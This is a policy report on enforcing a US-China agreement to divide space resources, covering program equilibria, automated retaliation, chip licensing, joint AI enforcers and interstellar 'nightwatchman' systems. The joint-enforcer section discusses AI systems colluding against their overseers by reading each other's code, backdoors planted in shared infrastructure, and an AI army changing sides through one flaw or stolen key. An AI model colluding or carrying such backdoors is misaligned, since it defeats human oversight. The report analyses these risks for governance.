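All of these are conditional commitments, which take effect only if the other side does or fails to do something. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a shop's promise to match competitors' prices, which takes away their reason to cut prices.

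*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out the theory for an extreme case. Players submit computer programs that choose their actions for them, and each program can read the other's code.

In the earlier example of growing in step, each side gets 8 if both keep the agreement and 4 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 10, and suppose the other gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so in a single round both cheat and get 4. Now suppose both sides submit this program: if the other side's program is identical to this one, keep the agreement, and otherwise cheat. The programs match, so both sides get 8. If the United States submits anything else, China's program will cheat, and the United States will get at most 4. Neither side can gain by changing its program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

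Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. An uneven division of the solar system could therefore be as stable as an even one. The matching program is older than his paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to works from 1984, 1988 and 1998.

It is also fragile, since one extra space in either copy would make both sides cheat. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine sturdier programs that simulate the opponent's program to see what it does. One type keeps the agreement without checking its opponent in, say, 1% of cases, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, about 100 levels deep on average,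 until one simulation hits the 1% case and keeps the agreement, and every level above copies it. A program that always cheated would get an average payoff of only 4.06 against this one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of program, which cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although the reasoning looks circular. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. They also tested programs that had only partial information about each other, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation.

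Real states are much less transparent than these programs. A program's text determines what it will do, but a government can ignore its own constitution or replace its software the day after an inspection. Governments also keep secrets that affect what a fair bargain would be. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory to players with private information, but its programs can disclose that information reliably. States would need the inspections described earlier to do the same. Tennenholtz also assumes that the players share a computer that runs both programs faithfully, and that a faulty program hurts the player who submitted it and benefits everyone else. A faulty retaliation system could hurt everyone. Even perfect transparency would not deter a state that had made itself impossible to punish.

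### Retaliation without a decision

Forethought's paper on early deals suggests that each side could hand decisions about retaliation to AI systems programmed to retaliate even when doing so no longer serves a purpose. Moorhouse compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand" but expects AI to be far less crude.

Most published accounts describe the Dead Hand, officially called Perimeter, as only partly automatic. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker gained the authority to launch. The system may have made a war by mistake less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a secret threat cannot deter anyone, so an enforcement system for a space agreement would have to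 be public.

An automated retaliation system would also have to respond to much smaller events than a nuclear attack. If one side exceeded a quota by a few tonnes, the system might raise the other side's quota. If one side built an undeclared factory, the system might suspend the limits on the other side's industry, and if one side attacked the sensors, it might disable some of the attacker's machines. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends Cold War writing on such "graduated deterrence" to strategists thinking about AI.

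The right size for a penalty depends on how many violations go unpunished. Suppose a party takes 100 tonnes too much and keeps it even if caught. In the earlier example, the monitors and the adjudicator together catch 56% of violations, so the penalty must be worth at least 179 tonnes to cancel the average gain from cheating.

A penalty larger than the offence is dangerous when both sides use automatic systems. If each system treats the other's response as a new violation and multiplies it by the same factor, a 100-tonne violation leads to responses of 179, 319 and 569 tonnes, then a fourth of more than 1,000. To prevent this, both systems would have to accept the same ruling on who broke the agreement, and neither could retaliate against an authorised penalty.

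False alarms would also accumulate. If the chance of one in any year is *q*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of a false alarm per year | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

If both parties run such a system, the risk over 50 years is the same as that shown for 100 years. Low error rates are also hard to prove. A system that decides once a day whether to retaliate makes about 18,000 decisions in 50 years. To keep the risk of any wrongful retaliation in that period below 1%, it must wrongly retaliate in no more than about one in 1.8 million decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than five million realistic tests without an error.

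People have sometimes caught mistakes that a fully automatic system might have acted on. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. Graded responses would limit the damage from such errors, since most false alarms would trigger small, reversible penalties. The parties could require a human decision for the largest penalties, but then the victim could hesitate again.

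According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, but a system that launched nuclear weapons automatically would contradict it. Automatic enforcement between the United States and China would therefore probably have to rely on weaker threats.

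Automation also helps only if the victim might otherwise not dare to retaliate. Suppose the 20% chance of successful punishment in the earlier example was a 50% chance that the victim would dare to retaliate multiplied by a 40% chance that retaliation would work. An automatic system could raise the chance of successful punishment to 40% by making retaliation certain. But if a dominant actor has cut that chance to 5% by making itself nearly impossible to hurt, an automatic system as weak as the victim will not do much better. Katzke and Futerman recall that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, and they argue that superintelligence would undermine such weapons.

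### Building a penalty into one's own economy

A party could instead direct the threat at itself. In Moorhouse's version, each country would build the terms of the deal into AI systems that could damage its own assets if it defected. One advantage against a dominant actor is that these systems would already be inside its defences.

A deposit held by a third party would be simpler, but it would be far too small to deter cheating because countries can't deposit wealth that doesn't exist yet. Moorhouse makes the same point about escrow in private deals. In Forethought's example, each country has 10 units when it signs and could later gain 5,000 by cheating.

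The device would therefore have to spread to new factories as the owner built them. A winner that breaks the deal has 10,000 units instead of 5,000, so a device that is certain to work has to destroy more than half of what the winner owns to deter cheating. A device with a 50% chance of working has to destroy three-quarters, even if the winner is cautious and has logarithmic utility. A device connected to only 40% of the winner's industry would leave it with 6,000 units, so the winner would still gain by cheating.

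Moorhouse objects that the other side must still verify the device. The United States might design an AI that could detect any American violation, but China would find it hard to confirm that the AI would then do what the United States claimed. China would have to check the declared American factories for hidden off switches, as well as look for secret factories.

Moorhouse suggests mutual inspection. Inspectors could set off a random sample of the devices, at some cost to the owner. If 10% were duds, 30 tests would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the owner had a secret code that disabled every device at once, every device would pass inspection until the owner used the code.

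A rival could also try to set off a device that has no off switch. China, for example, might do more damage to American industry by forging evidence of an American violation or breaking into the device's computers than by attacking openly. A country would be more exposed to this the more honestly it built its device. A device that shut industry down temporarily would be safer than one that destroyed it, since the owner could recover from a mistake.

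### Machines that need permission

Licences could produce such a shutdown, because the guarantee processors described earlier could make a chip stop working when its licence expires. Aarne and Petrie distinguish *verification-based* agreements from *ruleset-based* ones. In a verification-based agreement, chips provide proof of what they are doing, and states have to respond to violations by other means, probably including abandoning their own limits. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips also block forbidden work.

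The chips accept new rules only if all or most of the parties sign them, so no state can change the rules alone. Each set of rules expires, for example after three months, and the chips then lock down unless the parties have signed a replacement or an extension.

In space, similar locks could control mining robots and factories. Normally the wronged party has to find a violator's machines and get past their defences. With licences, it only has to withhold its signature, and the violator has to break the locks. Licences would also stop chips that had been falsely reported missing, because smuggled chips would shut down when their licences ran out.

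Aarne and Petrie consider using such controls in physical machines quite speculative. One open question is how to prevent an owner from replacing the controlling chip with an unrestricted one during a war. A state that can make its own chips could also leave gradually by producing ones without locks, though others would have time to react if they noticed.

With three-month licences, a factory that doubled every month could grow eightfold before it had to stop. Daily licences would stop it sooner, but an ordinary communications failure could then shut down an honest party's industry.

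With only two signatories, neither rule for renewal works well. If one signature is enough, a violator can renew its own licences. If both must sign, either country can shut down the other's industry to punish a violation or to extract a concession. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the licensing system and then refuses to renew licences for everyone else's. A third signatory would help if any two could renew a licence, but two of them could then make demands of the third.

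Enforcement in hardware might be expected to make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable, and they use a simple model to explain why. Staying in the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

Here U is the value of winning, *d* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *w* is the chance that the side that defects first wins if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement holds if *w* is below about 74%.

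When chips only report violations, a state that detects one can drop its own limits immediately, so *w* stays close to 50%. When chips enforce the rules, a state that has learned to break the locks can get ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked, so *w* may be much higher. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a violation that could be decisive within hours, because reporting would be too slow, but they do not find that scenario plausible at present.

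The model gives less reason to expect a division of space to hold after one side has won. On Moorhouse's figures, U is about 1.08 under logarithmic utility and 2 under linear utility. Before the race, a 10% risk of catastrophe keeps the cautious state in the agreement whatever its chance of winning. Afterwards, the risk of catastrophe, *d*, is close to zero and the winner's chance of success, *w*, is close to 1, so even the cautious state would gain by defecting unless the locks still worked. Locks may therefore be most useful when a winner has the most reason and the greatest ability to break them.

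### A joint enforcer

The jointly built, AI-run military that Moorhouse suggests would act against whichever side broke the deal.

Governments have had good reason not to create such a force with human soldiers. Its officers would have home countries, families and ambitions, and anyone who won them over could rule the world. If joint design could make an AI's motives tamper-proof, as Moorhouse hopes, it would largely remove this risk. An AI also has no relatives to threaten, and its builders could test it against thousands of simulated coups before giving it weapons.

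But people still have to design, update and supply the enforcer, and each of these jobs gives someone a chance to capture it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that participants might plant backdoors in infrastructure they develop together. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that America's National Security Agency has already done something similar by deliberately weakening two US encryption standards. Whoever approves the enforcer's software updates could make it favour one party after it has passed every test, but without updates it would become obsolete. A supplier could withhold chips or spare parts in a crisis.

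AI would probably make bribery and divided loyalties less of a problem, but capture could also become more complete and harder to notice. A plotter who wants to take over a human army has to persuade many people, any of whom might talk, whereas an army of identical AI systems could change sides all at once because of a single flaw or stolen key.

Using several different AI systems to check each other would reduce that risk, unless they colluded. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that read each other's code partly because they worry that AI systems will cooperate against the people overseeing them. Letting two states' AIs read each other's code could help the states keep an agreement, but it could also help the AIs collude.

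The enforcer would also have to keep up with the parties' growth. If its strength stayed the same while a violator's industry doubled every month, an initial tenfold advantage would disappear in less than four months. The enforcer could run its own factories, but then it would become a growing power that neither country controlled. It could instead rely on contributions from the parties, but a violator would stop making them.

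### Merging instead of policing

The parties could avoid some of this by preventing either from getting far ahead. Moorhouse suggests centralising functions that both countries perform, so that they become more dependent on each other. He cites the early members of the European Union, which gradually merged functions such as trade policy, partly to make conflict less thinkable.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose doing this with AI development itself. They think AI disarmament has no chance because the same systems have enormous civilian benefits. A promise to share each new model would be easy to keep, since both countries can use the same model at once. But it would not be credible, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

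They therefore want the two governments to merge leading American and Chinese labs into one lab and channel their AI investment into it, so that it remains the best in the world. The lab would produce one base model and tailor a version to each country. The governments would also split *inference compute*, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally. Otherwise one country might be able to run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

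In this design, the penalty for either country leaving the joint lab would be losing access to its future work. One advantage over a joint army is that each country could leave with a copy of the latest model if the lab broke up. But the penalty is credible only while the joint lab is ahead of any secret one, so inspectors would still have to find hidden projects and check that the computing power was evenly split. Even with equal access to AI, the countries would still have to divide asteroids and other space resources, which can't be copied like a model. If one of them could build factories faster, it could still pull ahead.

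The politics are also difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important AI decisions to be made within the two countries rather than between them, based on national and political self-interest. It sees a role for engagement on safety, a much smaller step than merging the countries' best labs.

### Mutual sabotage

States could also threaten to wreck each other's AI projects without agreeing on any joint system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes options that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests such a standoff may arise by default.

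Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to punish an attack afterward as in nuclear deterrence. A state can therefore act while it is still strong enough to succeed. The threat is also easier to believe than a promise to avenge a violation that has already succeeded, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it has an obvious interest in acting.

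Acting early, though, requires judging how close a rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal allows. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says such deterrence assumes there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. If a few algorithmic discoveries can take a project from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, there may be no such level.

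The sabotage also has to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage such projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. Their argument is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace.

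MAIM could at best help a space agreement hold for a while. It might prevent either side from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but a state could stay below that threshold and still take more than its share of the asteroids. Once one side had AI strong enough to protect its own data centres, the threat would no longer restrain it.

Aarne and Petrie describe a less destructive version, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding licences that the chips would need to run. A state that stopped a rival's project by mistake could then let it restart the next day, which would be impossible if it had bombed the data centre.

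## Enforcement across interplanetary and interstellar distances

A state could send inspectors or bombers to a rival's suspicious factory on Earth within days. A factory orbiting Jupiter could grow for years before anyone arrived to stop it, and one at another star could grow for more than a decade.

News of a violation travels at the speed of light, but an enforcement craft is much slower. Let L be the total delay between the start of a violation and the craft's arrival, and let D be the time the violator's industry takes to double. When the craft arrives, the industry will have grown by a factor of

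2^(L/D)

This formula and the growth figures below are this report's own arithmetic. They assume that someone notices the violation as soon as its light reaches Earth, that a craft leaves at once, and that nothing else limits growth.

| Site of the violation | One-way light time | Travel time | Growth if industry doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
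| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 days | 0.6% | 7% |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 8 months | 1.6-fold | 256-fold |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 2.7 years | 6.5-fold | 6 billion-fold |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.25 years | 8.5 years, at half the speed of light | 6,900-fold | Limited by raw material |

Inside the solar system, nearly all of the delay in enforcement is travel time. The distance from Earth to Mars varies from 54.6 to 401 million km, according to The Space Review, so a signal takes at most 22 minutes. The trip takes more than 15,000 times as long, and it could start late because fuel-efficient departures for Mars are possible only about every 26 months. An enforcer that had just missed a departure window would arrive 34 months after the violation, by which time an industry that doubled every year would have grown sevenfold. A faster craft would help only if it could stop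 at its destination. NASA's New Horizons probe reached Jupiter 13 months after launch but was moving far too fast to go into orbit there.

For Proxima Centauri, L is 12.75 years, the signal's travel time plus the craft's. Monthly doubling could not continue for that long, because a factory that started at 1,000 tonnes would use up a planet as massive as Earth in a little over five years.

L also includes any time before detection. The forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country could build up slowly and stealthily in space until it reached a critical mass. If nobody noticed for two years, an industry that doubled every year would be four times larger before the response began.

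The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* says that authority in early civilisations moved at the speed of the human body. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, such as the voyage from England to Australia in the 19th century. A signal reaches even Neptune in about four hours, but the delay to Proxima Centauri is about 17 times as long as that three-month limit. Enforcement within the solar system would still be harder than the signal delays suggest. A ship that carried orders to Australia could also carry soldiers, whereas orders to Mars would arrive in minutes and any force to back them up would take months.

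### Enforcement on the spot

Inside the solar system, the parties could avoid most of the delay by putting the means of enforcement beside each mine before work starts and controlling it from Earth. A message to Mars and back takes at most 45 minutes, during which an industry that doubles every year grows by 0.006%. People or an AI adjudicator on Earth could examine the evidence and order a shutdown, so the parties would not need a superintelligent judge on Mars.

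The permanent instruments described earlier could measure a mine's power use and output, and licensed chips could stop its machines. A fuel depot could refuse to supply unlicensed craft, although a mining company could get around this by making its own propellant from asteroid ice.

Some violations, such as an attack on the monitor itself, would be too fast for a 45-minute exchange. Mars also passes behind the Sun about every 26 months, when mission controllers usually stop sending commands for around two weeks. An industry that doubled every month would grow by 38% in that time. Relay satellites could keep the link open, but the parties might also want *pre-authorised shutdowns*. They would agree in advance which readings allowed a monitor to act alone and what it could do.

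A cautious version would let the monitor stop only the construction of new machines, and leave existing ones running until Earth confirmed or cancelled the order. False alarms would then do fairly little harm. For an honest owner whose industry doubled every year, a six-week wait for a ruling, as in the lunar example, would leave that industry about 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The delay matters so much only because the violator keeps doubling, so limits on self-replication would address the source of the danger. One option is a counter in each machine that limits how many generations of descendants it can have. If the limit were ten generations, and every machine made one copy per generation, one machine could become at most 1,024, even if nobody on Earth noticed. But a machine with a broken counter could have unlimited descendants.

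A shortage of parts would be harder to hack. An agreement might let factories in space make everything except their own control chips, which would have to come from Earth. Travel time would then slow the violator instead of the enforcer. If each factory needed ten chips, an owner with 1,000 spares could build only 100 more factories. This would work until somebody built a chip factory in space, so inspectors would have to treat any attempt to build one as a serious violation.

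A monitor on site is also within the violator's reach. If the violator destroyed it, Earth would know within the hour but could not send a replacement for months. The locks would therefore have to work without it, for example by shutting the machines down when the monitor's signal stopped. Any local force would also have to grow with the mine, the same difficulty a joint enforcer near Earth would face.

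### A nightwatchman on every probe

An enforcement system at another star would have to judge violations itself as well as stop them, because control from Earth would be too slow. A report from Proxima Centauri and Earth's reply would take 8.5 years in total, long enough for an industry that doubled every year to grow about 360-fold.

One answer is to put a superintelligent enforcer, called a nightwatchman, on every interstellar probe. The *AI 2040* supplement spends one sentence on the idea, which Forethought quotes, and says the nightwatchman's only job is to stop colonies from launching probes to seize other people's resources. According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the *AI 2040* team kept the space material out of the main text partly because it worried about how readers in Washington would react.

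The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought credits the idea to people at the former Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, among others, and to a forum comment by Avi Parrack. Parrack imagined a capable but "verifiably restrained" system made of safe AIs, simpler enforcement programs or both.

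Forethought's version would protect property and also stop colonies from creating suffering on an astronomical scale, wasting resources in a race to claim territory, or destroying the universe. Some physicists think that empty space may be only temporarily stable. If so, someone might be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path, so nobody could punish the culprit afterwards. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

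Suppose the United States and China have divided up the nearby stars, and an American probe leaves for Proxima Centauri. Under the proposal, the probe would have to carry a nightwatchman, which would gain and keep a decisive strategic advantage within the new colony. To do so, it would monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligence. Any such superintelligence would have to be aligned with the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it.

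The colony could otherwise govern itself. If it wanted to send a probe to another star, the nightwatchman would check that the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against racing. It would not let the probe leave if the star belonged to China. The rule would spread with the settlers without further action from Earth.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchman could optionally collect taxes for public goods and enforce contracts between distant colonies that asked it to. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to use some resources as the other wishes. If Andy cheats, Earl does not find out for 2 million years, far too late for the tit-for-tat that supports cooperation in repeated games. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could stop Andy at once.

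Forethought would exempt craft that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology. The exemption would presumably cover Breakthrough Starshot, a plan described in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) to push hundreds to thousands of tiny probes towards the Alpha Centauri system with a laser. A slow probe is less dangerous because a faster nightwatchman could overtake it. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42.5 years to reach Proxima Centauri, so a nightwatchman travelling at half the speed of light could leave almost 34 years later and still arrive first. If the first craft were just as fast, the nightwatchman could never catch up. Forethought admits that nobody knows how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous.

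Forethought also wants nightwatchmen to accept new rules from legitimate authorities. Even if everyone agreed on who those authorities were, updates would raise technical problems. Each nightwatchman would need to authenticate the message, probably by checking a digital signature, and the secret keys would have to stay secure for millennia, because anyone who stole them could change the rules everywhere. A signal also takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so different colonies would live under different rules for most of that time. Forethought expects that new science will require few updates, because researchers should have discovered most of the possible dangers before the first probe left.

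### A flaw in every copy

Forethought says the nightwatchmen must be 100% reliable, and explains in a footnote that this means far fewer than one expected failure across the whole future. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a nightwatchman and the target were 0.01 expected failures in total, each nightwatchman could have at most a one-in-10-trillion chance of ever failing. Testing could not establish this, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30 trillion realistic tests without a failure.

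Some risks multiply with the number of settled systems, which counts against settlement in general. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of some risks every century. Spreading out protects people from local disasters such as asteroid impacts but gives them more chances to cause a disaster that nobody can escape.

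If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony. Forethought suggests using very different designs to enforce the same rules, but points out that more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that every colony loses its protection is negligible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 9.6%.

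Ten designs are safer than one if the worst violation a rogue colony can commit is taking a neighbour's star, because they limit the damage, but a single design is safer if one colony can destroy everything. An agreement to divide resources would therefore favour multiple designs, while Forethought's more ambitious rules might not.

Putting two systems of different design aboard each probe could reduce both risks. If either system could block a forbidden act and their flaws were independent, a probe would be unprotected only 0.01% of the time. But either could then shut down a colony by mistake, and it isn't clear how two systems that disagreed could both hold a decisive strategic advantage.

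Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could provide the necessary reliability. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Engineers have done this for seL4, an operating system core with roughly 9,000 lines of code. A superintelligent AI would be vastly larger, but writing the specification may be a harder problem than the size. An engineer could at least try to state a rule like "no probe leaves without a copy" exactly, but nobody knows how to do so for "no astronomical suffering", and a proof would be worth little if the definition were wrong.

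This matters because Forethought's support depends on strong guarantees of narrow enforcement. Forethought thinks such guarantees will likely be possible eventually, but gives little evidence beyond work on structured transparency, which aims to let a system check specific facts without exposing other information. The verification methods discussed earlier can't yet come close to this for present-day AI.

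### What the nightwatchman would have to see

Forethought accepts that surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility in a star system, but hopes that nobody will need to watch individuals. That hope seems reasonable for launches, which would be hard to carry out without a large facility. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight days, and braking would add to that.

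Enforcing the rule against suffering would require much more intrusion. If people or other minds live as software, cruelty could happen inside a computer that looks ordinary from outside. Forethought makes a similar point about Earl and Andy, noting that a distant observer could not tell which kind of mind a computer was running. The nightwatchman would therefore have to inspect the computations themselves, which for digital people could mean inspecting their thoughts. A nightwatchman that protected only property could avoid such inspections.

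*What to do in a vulnerable universe* describes a less intrusive system suggested by Jacob Watts. Monitors built into a civilisation's infrastructure would alert others to threats, but they would instantly delete all irrelevant data and have little power of their own, so they would be less dangerous if somebody captured them. An alert would take years to travel between stars, so a colony would still need a local force to respond.

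The same post considers limiting each civilisation to fewer resources than it would need to cause a catastrophe, with a stronger enforcer to uphold the limit. Several civilisations could evade the limit by pooling their resources. The enforcer would also have to choose between spreading its forces out to respond quickly and concentrating them to win.

To address surveillance, Forethought proposes that the nightwatchmen eventually switch themselves off. They could do so once the expansion of the universe has carried distant galaxies too far apart to affect each other, because a disaster in one would then not spread to the rest. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* estimates that the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, will be isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. Forethought thinks most lives might come after the switch-off, but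 it concedes that nothing would then prevent large-scale suffering. Colonies within the same galaxy could also still harm each other.

The same commenter suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some settlers permanently out of danger much sooner. The settlers would be safe only if they got so far away that cosmic expansion kept a disaster from reaching them. Without that expansion, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch anything slower.

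Settlers might object to the arrangement even if it were reliable. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* discusses voyages that would last several generations. Those who arrived would live under a guard that their ancestors had accepted and that they could not remove. Forethought replies that this may be close to the least permanent control that could prevent a catastrophe. It admits that a code with too many rules could block moral progress, while one with too few would leave loopholes.

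### Could colonies govern themselves?

Long before Forethought's proposal, some writers had concluded that no central authority could work across interstellar distances. The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into groups with conflicting aims and little reason to trust each other, and that they would be too far apart for any government to police. Torres expected catastrophic wars and concluded that "every second of delayed colonization" would be immensely desirable (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). According to Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, the argument drew on *Dark Skies*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney.

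A reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and expresses concern that such arguments will delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The *Critique of A City on Mars*, published by the National Space Society, which promotes settlement, argues that distance would protect colonies by making rapid destruction less likely. The Space Review adds that Deudney relies on geopolitical theory developed for the surface of a sphere, where France and Germany always share a border, and does not adapt it to space settlements, whose distances from one another constantly change.

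The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case that distance protects defenders. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each using the energy of all its stars. Lasers would give no warning, and on Wiblin's figures they could deliver enough energy in about a thousandth of a second to blow Earth apart. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away would be aiming with information that was 5 million years old when the beam arrived. Defenders living in moving habitats could be almost anywhere by then. A projectile could correct its course, but the defenders would have up to 250,000 years of warning and would only have to nudge it aside.

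An invasion fleet would do worst because it has to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that the ships must carry fuel for braking and must first accelerate that fuel. If a ship that carries all its own fuel must weigh ten times its payload to reach a certain speed, it must weigh about 100 times its payload to reach that speed and then stop. The ship's exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years as it slowed down.

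This argument is weaker for the stars that humans would settle first. A projectile fired from Proxima Centauri at 90% of the speed of light would give the solar system less than six months' warning. An attacker's information would be only 8.5 years old when its laser beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its velocity by 1 km per second could still be 270 million km from its expected position, but a young colony might depend on a planet and a few mines, which it could not move. Wiblin stresses that the defender's advantage belongs to mature, dispersed civilisations, and that humanity today is extremely vulnerable. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that new technology gives attackers the advantage in near-future space conflict.

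A self-governing colony would also need surveillance. Wiblin notes that defenders would have to find and destroy any self-replicating probes that slipped into their territory, which would require an almost perfect monitoring system. The colony would at least control that system, which many people would prefer.

If defence does dominate, colonies have less to fear from their neighbours, but a colony that has broken an agreement could also use its defences against an enforcement fleet sent from Earth. Wiblin expects that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and the same may be true of a star. An agreement to divide the stars would then depend on stopping forbidden probes before they left.

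Defence dominance therefore supports both self-government in most matters and Forethought's demand that any enforcer arrive with the first settlers. How much that enforcer should do depends partly on physics. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay or anything like it, the case for an almost perfectly reliable enforcer is much weaker. It would also be weaker if advanced civilisations tended to reach similar moral views, a possibility that *What to do in a vulnerable universe* takes seriously. Parties that wanted only to protect their shares might then settle for the narrower enforcer in *AI 2040*, a nightwatchman that controls departures and otherwise leaves the colony alone.

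## Changing the rules without undoing the commitment

An enforcer that nobody can remove will also enforce any mistakes its makers wrote into the rules. Negotiators who divide the solar system before the AI transition may misjudge which resources matter, which activities are dangerous, or who deserves a share, so they need some way to change the rules later. But a stronger party could use any such process to escape the rules. A dominant actor would rather amend an agreement than attack its enforcer, because amending it is easier and looks lawful.

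### A twenty-year deal

The simplest design lets the agreement expire. In Forethought's paper on early deals, Moorhouse suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This would let the parties correct errors about what the resources are worth and about their own values. Those values may change, especially if leaders do not fully understand the AI advice they get. But an expiry date favours whichever side gains power during the term.

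That isn't always the side that started ahead. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements started after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought says the temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, and the definitive agreements capped any member at 40%. But other countries were catching up by then, whereas the leader in an AI transition might be pulling away.

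Suppose the United States and China sign the even split of 10,000 units from Moorhouse's example, but only for 20 years, and they use few of the resources before the deal expires. At signing, each has a 50% chance of winning a race, so on the same logarithmic scale, racing is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. By the time the deal expires, the American chance has risen to 80%, and racing is worth as much as a guaranteed 1,585 units to the United States and about 6 to China.

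Both sides would still do better by renewing the even split than by racing. But the United States now has much less to lose if the talks fail, so it will probably ask for more. Moorhouse does not work out the new terms, which depend on how the two sides bargain.

| Terms at renewal | United States | China | Value of such a deal to each side at signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old terms | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
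| Equal shares of the surplus | 5,789 | 4,211 | 4,937 |
| Nash bargaining | 7,854 | 2,146 | 4,105 |
| A final offer from the United States | 9,994 | 6 | 251 |

The surplus is what remains after each side receives what its chances in a race are worth to it. Nash bargaining, a standard model, picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. The last column assumes that at signing, each side thinks the two are equally likely to be the one with the 80% chance at renewal.

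So the parties might lose almost nothing or nearly everything by renegotiating, although even the outcome in the last row is better than the 100 units that racing was worth at the start. A larger shift would leave less to bargain over. At odds of 99 to 1, any terms the United States would prefer to racing would give China at most about 880 units.

An intelligence explosion could easily produce such odds within 20 years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would bring the renewal forward if AI development sped up. But the leader would probably do most of the computing, so it would largely control when the law expired.

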